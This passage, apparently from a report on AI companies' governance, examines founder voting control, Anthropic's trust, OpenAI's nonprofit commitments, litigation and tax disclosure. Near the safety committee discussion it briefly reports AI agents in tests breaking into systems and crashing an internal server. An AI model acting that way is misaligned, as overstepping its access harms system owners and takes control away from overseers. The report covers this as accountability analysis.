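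Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a company preparing to list can still make new safety commitments. The day after Altman's interview, Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company and called for slower AI development. Anthropic went ahead with its listing two months later. But promising access was probably a much smaller sacrifice than pausing would have been. By Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. OpenAI faces the same competitive pressure.

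Postponing the listing may even hurry OpenAI, because it gives the company more reason to reach the technological milestone that would also release Amazon's $35 billion. A costly safety decision probably depends most on who can overrule the managers. OpenAI could seek voting arrangements like Anthropic's and still publish its accounts.

### Plans for less frequent reports

Listed companies in the United States publish an annual report and three quarterly ones. On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to let them replace the quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, the SEC's chair noted that companies would still decide how often to announce their earnings (Atkins, 2026). They would also have to keep reporting certain major events, such as an important new contract or a director's departure, usually within four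 business days.

Supporters of such changes argue that frequent reports are expensive and encourage managers to think only about the next quarter. The second point resembles Altman's case for staying private, and half-yearly reporting might make a slow, careful model release easier to defend. Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reports that bodies representing investment advisers and analysts, including the CFA Institute, object that outsiders would know less and that advisers and their clients would pay more. In *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), the campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them against the plan. Organised campaigns can inflate such totals, so they are weak evidence of what most investors think. Accounting scholars at the University of Pennsylvania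 argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The plan was still a proposal in late November.

An AI developer's finances can change a lot in six months. Early reports on Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gave revenue of $16.8 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%, a measure that leaves out some costs. The filing of 2 November showed an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, after a profit in the second. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If the company reported only twice a year and announced nothing in between, outsiders might not learn of such a change until the following year.

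## Founder shares and trusts: who can outvote public shareholders

Company law gives shareholders four main ways to act on something worrying in a company's reports: voting on directors and major decisions, proposing resolutions, inspecting company records and suing. A company can weaken each of these and still list its shares.

### Ten votes a share

If every share has one vote, nobody can be sure of winning a shareholder vote without more than half the shares. Many technology companies let their founders keep control with fewer shares by giving them Class B shares with ten votes each and selling Class A shares with one vote each to the public.

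If a founder holds only Class B shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else holds Class A shares, with one vote each, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of all the shares has 10*x*/(1 + 9*x*) of the votes. This is a majority when *x* is more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. In a company with 110 shares, for example, a founder with ten shares has 100 votes, as many as all the other shareholders together. With eleven of the 110 shares, the founder has 110 votes to their 99. The founder needs a larger stake if others also own Class B shares.

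By the same formula, Musk must own at least 32% of SpaceX's shares to have 82.4% of the votes, so he could sell a large part of his holding and keep his majority. According to SpaceX, Class B holders also elect most of the board, and Musk chooses those directors for as long as he has most of the Class B votes. If Class B shrank to 5% of all shares, its holders would have only about a third of the total vote but could still elect most of the board.

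Zuckerberg has over half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Alphabet has a third class of shares with no votes, which it can give to staff or sell without reducing the voting power of its founders, Page and Brin. The two have a majority only when they vote together, so a disagreement between them could let other shareholders decide.

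### A resolution that most outside shareholders backed

Under SEC rules, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can usually put a resolution to a vote at its annual meeting. Most resolutions are advisory, but if a board ignores a majority vote, shareholders may vote against its directors at the next election.

In May 2024 a shareholder resolution from the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information, and on how well the company was dealing with it. The resolution won about 17% of all votes, and about 54% of those not controlled by Meta's management. By these figures, outside shareholders cast only about three in ten of the votes, so the resolution would have failed even if all of them had backed it. Meta's directors could ignore the result with little risk, because Zuckerberg's votes decide whether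 they keep their seats.

At Microsoft, by contrast, a resolution can pass if it persuades enough investors, because no founder has a blocking vote.

Getting a resolution onto the ballot has also become harder. In November 2025 SEC staff said they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude resolutions during the coming annual meeting season, which left companies freer to decide for themselves which resolutions to exclude. A Texas law passed that year lets listed companies based in the state require anyone proposing a resolution to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company, thresholds that few ordinary savers could meet.

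### Controlled companies

Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent of its management. Independent directors must also oversee executive pay and the choice of board candidates. A controlled company, in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules, but it still needs an audit committee of independent directors to oversee its accounts.

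SpaceX and Anthropic both describe themselves as controlled companies, and SpaceX said it would use the exemptions available to such companies. The usual justification for these exemptions is that a controlling owner can already supervise managers and has money at stake. That reasoning is weaker at SpaceX, where the controlling owner, Elon Musk, is also the chief executive. Independent directors could at least question him with full access to company information, though they would need his votes to stay on the board.

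### Anthropic's five share classes

Ten-vote shares would not have given Anthropic's founders control for long. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. On those figures, each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. After their donations they would own about 2%, which would carry only 17% of the votes even at ten votes a share.

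Anthropic instead separated control from the number of shares its founders own.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
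| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The number of Class F votes changes so that the class always has 50.1% of the total. If Class A has 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion, and both numbers rise when the company sells new Class A shares. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, so their majority is larger than 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that a founder keeps a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their shares.

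Public shareholders can win a general vote if the founders are divided. When no majority of the founders still in the LLC can agree, Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as Class A votes. If Class A shareholders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and it passes. The Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so three founders could keep it in place for decades.

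Founders can give shares away and keep the votes. Rijo found two contracts among Anthropic's exhibits that permanently let Amodei vote the shares held by two charities.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so they can't use their large investments to outvote the founders. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes, when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

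### How the trust chooses directors

Class T shares give the trustees no say in most shareholder votes. Their power comes from choosing most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees also advise the company but have no authority over its strategy or daily management. If directors refused to delay a model, for example, the trustees could replace them but could not order the delay themselves.

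This power depends on the trustees filling their seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since May, so the trust's directors were only three of the six serving. Under the company's charter, the chief executive, Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he and the two other directors the trust had not chosen could outvote the trust's three. The trustees could have ended this by filling the empty seat.

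Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Lichtenberg reports that four of the five places were filled in late October. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well qualified to notice a dishonest executive or a reckless investment, but they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a safety test is good enough.

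### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic created the trust because the company's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. For about three years after announcing the trust in 2023, the company did not publish the agreement that set out the trustees' powers.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers described how the trust arrangement could be changed. The trustees could change it with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the company's directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders. The required majority would rise as Anthropic's technology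 became more powerful, but the lawyers did not give the percentages.

AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI developers, argued that nobody could judge the trust without those percentages. If a few investors had enough votes to remove the trustees' powers, the trustees might avoid upsetting them without the investors ever having to act. The site suspected that Anthropic was withholding the agreement because its terms were weak. It also worried about a clause that let the company and some long-standing shareholders "enforce" the trust. This was probably less alarming than it sounded, because a trust set up for a purpose has no named beneficiaries who can sue, so someone else needs the right to make trustees follow the rules.

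Critics later obtained Anthropic's charter, a public document that sets out the rights of each share class. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that the crucial information was still in the trust agreement. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the amended charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might limit whom the trustees could appoint.

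A paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June described the investors' power to end the trust as a real difference from OpenAI's structure. Anthropic was still keeping the terms secret when it began meeting stock market investors, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German four days before the public filing.

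Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares generally have no votes, which addresses one of AI Lab Watch's main fears, that the two companies might have enough votes to overrule the trustees. But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders can overrule the trustees with the employees' support, and they will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share until enough of them have left for the trust to take over.

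The people best placed to overrule the trustees are therefore the managers and staff whom the trustees' directors supervise. Employees could be a useful check on the founders, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But they also own shares and depend on the company for their jobs. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the staff backed the chief executive against the board. According to Rijo, employees who leave Anthropic for a competitor lose their Class E shares, which keeps them out of any vote to overrule the trustees.

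### Inspecting records

Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf, for example against directors who ignored a danger, usually have to set out specific facts before a judge will let the case proceed. The right to inspect company records helps them find those facts.

Delaware, where Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Judges there had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and messages. The new law generally limits shareholders to formal records such as board minutes, papers prepared for the board and recent annual accounts. Shareholders must also describe their purpose in reasonable detail and show that the records relate to it. A judge can order the company to hand over more if the shareholder proves a compelling need, or if the company failed to keep proper minutes.

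Suppose an Anthropic engineer warns a manager that a safety test is faulty, and the manager never tells the board. A shareholder who inspects the board's papers may find no record of the warning, even though the engineer's messages would have revealed it. Supporters of the change to a fixed list of documents argue that broad requests had become expensive and that companies needed clear limits. A fixed list makes requests cheaper to answer, but it is least useful to shareholders when managers have kept the board uninformed.

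### Arbitration instead of class actions

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The shareholder who brought that case had owned nine Tesla shares. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, but by then Texas had made such cases much harder to bring. A 2025 law lets listed Texas companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had also moved to Texas, chose the full 3%, which in a company worth $1 trillion would be $30 billion of shares.

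SpaceX's own rules go further by prohibiting class actions, in which many investors sue together, and sending shareholder disputes to arbitration and the Texas Business Court, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a judge. Hearings are usually closed, and the parties have little right to appeal.

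An investor who lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement would rarely find it worthwhile to pay for lawyers and experts alone. A class action spreads the cost over thousands of people. It can also bring internal documents into open court, where customers and journalists can read them, whereas arbitration may keep the same evidence private.

The SEC made compulsory arbitration clauses easier to adopt. Its staff had long discouraged companies from listing with them, and the investment firm Carlyle dropped one in 2012 after objections. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer affect its decision to let a registration statement take effect, and that it would check only whether the company had properly disclosed the clause. The SEC reasoned that federal law favours arbitration agreements and that nothing in the securities laws overrides this.

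Anthropic probably couldn't copy SpaceX's terms, because another 2025 Delaware law generally requires companies to let shareholders bring such claims in at least one Delaware court.

Companies can fairly complain that lawyers take a large part of many class action settlements, and that the company often funds what investors receive, so current shareholders compensate former ones. But banning class actions may not save SpaceX much money. Lawyers told Law360 that investors will certainly challenge SpaceX's rules in court and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

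### Protection from whom?

Supporters say founder control lets a listed company keep the freedom that Altman wanted from staying private. With one vote per share, investors could replace a board that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. Anthropic's founders could outvote those investors. The company described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report.

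Investors also accepted these terms. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Later buyers could read about it before they invested. Such arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

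Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have fallen behind by 2.4 points, by Ritter's figures. But founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, so their companies might have done well with a single class too. Three years is also short compared with how long a founder can stay in charge, and a high share price is little evidence that a company treats people outside it well.

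The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that permanent founder control becomes riskier over time. A founder who was the best person to lead a company at 35 may not be at 60. As founders sell or give away shares, they also bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. If Anthropic's founders kept only 2% of the company, they would lose $2 of every $100 that a bad decision cost its shareholders. This could help AI safety, because they would also gain less from rushing out a dangerous model.

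A founder with a secure voting majority can make reckless decisions, such as cutting safety testing, as well as careful ones. Outside shareholders are sometimes more cautious than the founder. At Meta, most of them wanted to know more about the harm its AI might do, but Zuckerberg outvoted them.

Anthropic partly answers this objection because trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors who can dismiss Amodei. This check works only if the directors are willing to use that power and the founders fail to win over the employees. SpaceX has no comparable body. Musk is its chief executive, chairs its board and controls the election of every director, so he can replace the board that oversees him.

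## Public benefit status and nonprofit parents: who can enforce the stated purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose, unlike the directors of SpaceX, which is an ordinary corporation. How much this duty protects the public depends on who can sue directors who neglect it.

### What Delaware law requires

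Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter.

The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give the company's stated public benefit against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. If a board could either release a model now and earn an extra $2 billion or spend three more months testing it, either choice could be lawful. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

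At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress towards them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of shares. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, investors would together need about 24,100 shares. If Anthropic had stayed private and reached the $2 trillion value it briefly had on its first day of trading, they would have needed about $40 billion of shares. A listing therefore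 makes the stated purpose much easier for shareholders to enforce, though they would still have to show that the board's decision was indefensible.

Users, workers without shares and the general public can't sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for giving too much weight to profit. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from the public benefit. Someone harmed by a chatbot may still sue under other laws, such as those on defective products.

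### How xAI dropped its benefit status

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but state records show that it had ended this status by May 2024. xAI did not announce the change, and most outsiders learned of it only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

Anyone could have found the change in xAI's Nevada filing, but nobody had a duty to tell xAI's users about it, and users had no vote on it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its own public purpose.

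### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Members of the public could read the nonprofit's tax returns, but if they thought it was not following its mission, they generally had to persuade an attorney general to act.

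In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Any further profit would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI announced the cap but did not publish its full agreements with investors, and the subsidiary published no accounts. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. The public had no part in that decision, which would reduce what the nonprofit might receive.

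The nonprofit's control failed in November 2023, when employees and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Altman. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and in March 2024 published only a summary of the findings, which outsiders could not check against the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety.

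In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI safety lawyers and advocates. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier, after news of the plan emerged, and hired her own legal and financial advisers. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Jennings's office credits its own prompting and Bonta's for the change of plan. The attorneys general had the power to compel OpenAI to act, which the petitioners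 lacked.

### The Foundation's stake and its power over the board

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 removed the profit cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors received the rest.

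The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk since. If all $122 billion of OpenAI's 2026 fundraising bought new shares, the earlier shareholders kept $730 billion of a company worth $852 billion, or about 86% of it. The Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22.3%, worth $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. The fall would be smaller if OpenAI has not yet issued the shares for Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

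The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on this percentage. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could choose to give up the Class N shares, and the Foundation would then lose these powers.

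The larger weakness is that the two boards are almost the same. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors with business experience may understand the company better, but on the Foundation's board they have to judge decisions they made on the company's board.

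### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI made about 20 commitments, and in return the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose its reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments, and Delaware obtained largely the same terms. The main ones are below.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule itself, but not how OpenAI defines "safety and security" |
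| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | The power in outline, but not the contract and board resolution that define it |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The duty to give notice, which goes to the attorney general |
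| Senior company staff are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | Nothing about what they discuss |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The promise, but not the agreement that carries it out |
| The company reports every year on progress towards its mission | The whole report, though OpenAI had published none by September 2026, a month before the first was due |

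The yearly report goes further than Delaware law, which requires a statement only every two years and only to shareholders. The rule on safety decisions is also stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, because a board that delayed a dangerous model would not need to weigh the lost revenue.

Only the attorneys general can enforce these terms directly. California and OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to ask questions or go to court, but not a veto. The attorney general can also hire experts to examine the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. Users and employees, who are not parties to the agreement, can send evidence to the attorneys general but can't make them use it.

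The attorneys general are an accountability forum in Bovens's sense because they can question OpenAI, judge its answers and sue. But they have many other duties and rely heavily on information from OpenAI. According to California's memorandum, the attorney general's decision depended on that information being accurate.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control of the company was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Testimony in May 2026 from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, partly contradicts this. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Kolter, the only Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, also said nobody had resisted the requests. The public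 still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The Hugging Face incident raised new doubts. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its tests. The campaign rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions. That may be too harsh, because staff can misjudge a danger even if directors put the mission first. The incident is stronger evidence that the committee may not have known enough to act. Its members work part-time, they have no publicly known staff for overseeing the company, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told them about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

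### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to try to enforce its original purpose, alleging that its leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations were unconditional and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

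The court never ruled on the merits of Musk's suit against OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

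Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when a person learned enough to sue. A successful appeal might lead only to another trial, since no court has ruled on the main accusation.

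Although Musk lost, the case made public many documents that OpenAI had no duty to publish. They included the founders' emails about money and control, and private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered a for-profit structure and worried about misleading Musk. Before the trial, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he wrote for the board in 2023, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. That testimony became public in November 2025, two years after the board dismissed Altman.

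Kolter's evidence about delayed models also comes from the trial. In other testimony, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description is hard to reconcile with the attorneys general's terms, which give a Foundation committee final authority over releases. However, Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's full role.

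Few outsiders could bring a lawsuit like Musk's against OpenAI. He could argue that his donations gave him a legal interest in the charity, and he could afford years of litigation. He also owned a competing AI developer, so he had commercial reasons to weaken OpenAI. His lawyers chose evidence that suited his claims about the company's origins, and the public learned much more about those origins than about how OpenAI tests its current models.

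### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. The four nonprofits tried a legal route that does not require plaintiffs to be shareholders or donors. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

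The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems that AI agents have broken into. The law doesn't provide damages. A private plaintiff can ask for a court order or the return of money, but must first show that it lost money or property because of the practice.

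Concern about AI alone does not meet that condition, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had used staff time to fight a policy of the insurer Aetna. The nonprofits must still prove that they diverted resources because of the developers' conduct, and not just to prepare a lawsuit.

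Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and the insurance warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement. Securities law required Anthropic to warn investors about its risks, and within days plaintiffs who may own no shares were citing that warning in court.

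The nonprofits will find it hard to win an order that stops five of the world's largest AI developers from building new models. Such an order would be extraordinarily broad, and a judge may decide that the choice belongs to legislators. The companies can also argue that a risk of future harm doesn't make their present conduct unlawful. The documented break-ins give the nonprofits a stronger case for a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests. If the case survives early challenges, the nonprofits may also be able to demand internal documents from the developers, whether private or listed.

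### Does benefit status change what directors do?

Sceptics see public benefit status as mainly reputational. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley may be so sure they are helping humanity that they fail to ask the right questions. A board with that confidence could write a sincere report on its own success every two years and still overlook the harm the company's products do.

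Others value the legal protection the status gives directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site, they would have felt obliged to accept an offer far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on users and refused.

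In 2010 a Delaware judge enforced this difference by striking down a takeover defence that Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against its minority shareholder eBay. Craigslist's founders wanted to protect its culture of public service, but the judge ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not use such a defence for a purpose unrelated to shareholder value.

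Benefit status probably matters less for everyday safety decisions, because an ordinary board can already delay a model if it believes an accident would damage the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgement. The status helps most when directors want to give up profit they don't expect to recover, for example by refusing a takeover or never releasing a lucrative model. AI developers may face such choices more often than most companies, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

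The law permits Anthropic's directors to put safety first but does not require it. Its trust can replace directors who refuse, although Ortutay reports that filling one of the trust's four seats also requires the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, because it has no nonprofit parent. OpenAI's rule is stricter. Its directors may not consider profit in safety decisions, and two state officials can take them to court. Those officials could make the rule easier to enforce by requiring OpenAI to publish the safety committee's contract and a record of the releases it has delayed.

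## Tax records and ownership registers

Anthropic and OpenAI have a stated public purpose, but they owe income tax like any other company. How much outsiders can learn about that tax depends on where a company operates, whether its shares are listed and whether a nonprofit controls it.

### What outsiders can see

US law keeps the tax returns of both companies and individuals confidential, and an official who leaks one can face up to five years in prison. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, after the Nixon administration tried to use tax records against its opponents. Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies report more honestly if their rivals can't read their returns. But confidentiality also prevents voters from checking whether the tax authority treats a large company leniently.

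A listed company must include a note on income tax in its audited accounts. The note separates current tax, which is roughly what the company owes for the year, from deferred tax, which it expects to pay or save later. It also explains why the company's tax rate differs from the standard 21%. Alphabet's accounts for 2024, for example, showed a profit of about $119.8 billion before tax and an income tax charge of $19.7 billion, a rate of 16.4%. Under a US accounting rule that took effect for listed companies' 2025 accounts, the note must also show separately the tax paid to federal, state and foreign governments.

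Listed companies may also have to reveal a large tax dispute. Microsoft told investors in October 2023 that the Internal Revenue Service wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for the years 2004 to 2013, a claim Microsoft contests. A private company in the same dispute could have kept it secret unless the case went to court.

| Organisation | Public tax record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
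| OpenAI's company | None for the group; a British subsidiary files accounts | Tax that the group owes or pays |
| OpenAI Foundation | Form 990, a yearly nonprofit return | The company's revenue, costs and tax |
| Anthropic | Tax note in its audited accounts, public since October 2026 | The tax return |
| Alphabet | Tax note in its audited accounts | The tax return, and any figure for Google DeepMind |
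| DeepMind Technologies | Tax note in its UK accounts | Tax on DeepMind's work in other Alphabet companies |

Most large US nonprofits must file Form 990, a return covering their income, grants and senior salaries, and show it to anyone who asks. OpenAI's nonprofit reported revenue of $691,271 for 2024, nearly all of it from investments, and grants of $7.6 million. The company it controlled raised $6.6 billion that October, so the form showed very little about OpenAI's business. The return for 2025 should be more informative because it covers the reorganisation that gave the nonprofit its $130 billion stake. Even with an extension, it was due by mid-November 2026.

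The Foundation's tax status also affects how much it must give away. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. A public charity has no such minimum. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion but has not set a deadline.

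In Britain, DeepMind Technologies must publish its tax charge and explain any difference between that charge and tax at the standard 25% rate. How much of the Alphabet group's profit Britain can tax depends on the price that other Alphabet companies pay for DeepMind's research. The British tax authority can challenge that price if it differs from what independent companies would agree. Outsiders see only the resulting profit, so they can't judge whether the price is fair.

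### Why a fast-growing developer may owe little tax

A developer can report a large profit and owe very little tax without doing anything improper. Suppose a US developer lost $15 billion in its early years and then makes its first profit, of $10 billion. At 21%, the tax on the full profit would be $2.1 billion, but the earlier losses can reduce what the developer owes.

| Step | Deduction | Taxable profit left |
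|---|---|---|
| Profit in the accounts | | $10 billion |
| Extra deduction for share pay | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Research costs from earlier years | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Losses carried forward | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| **Federal tax at 21%** | | **$0.21 billion owed** |

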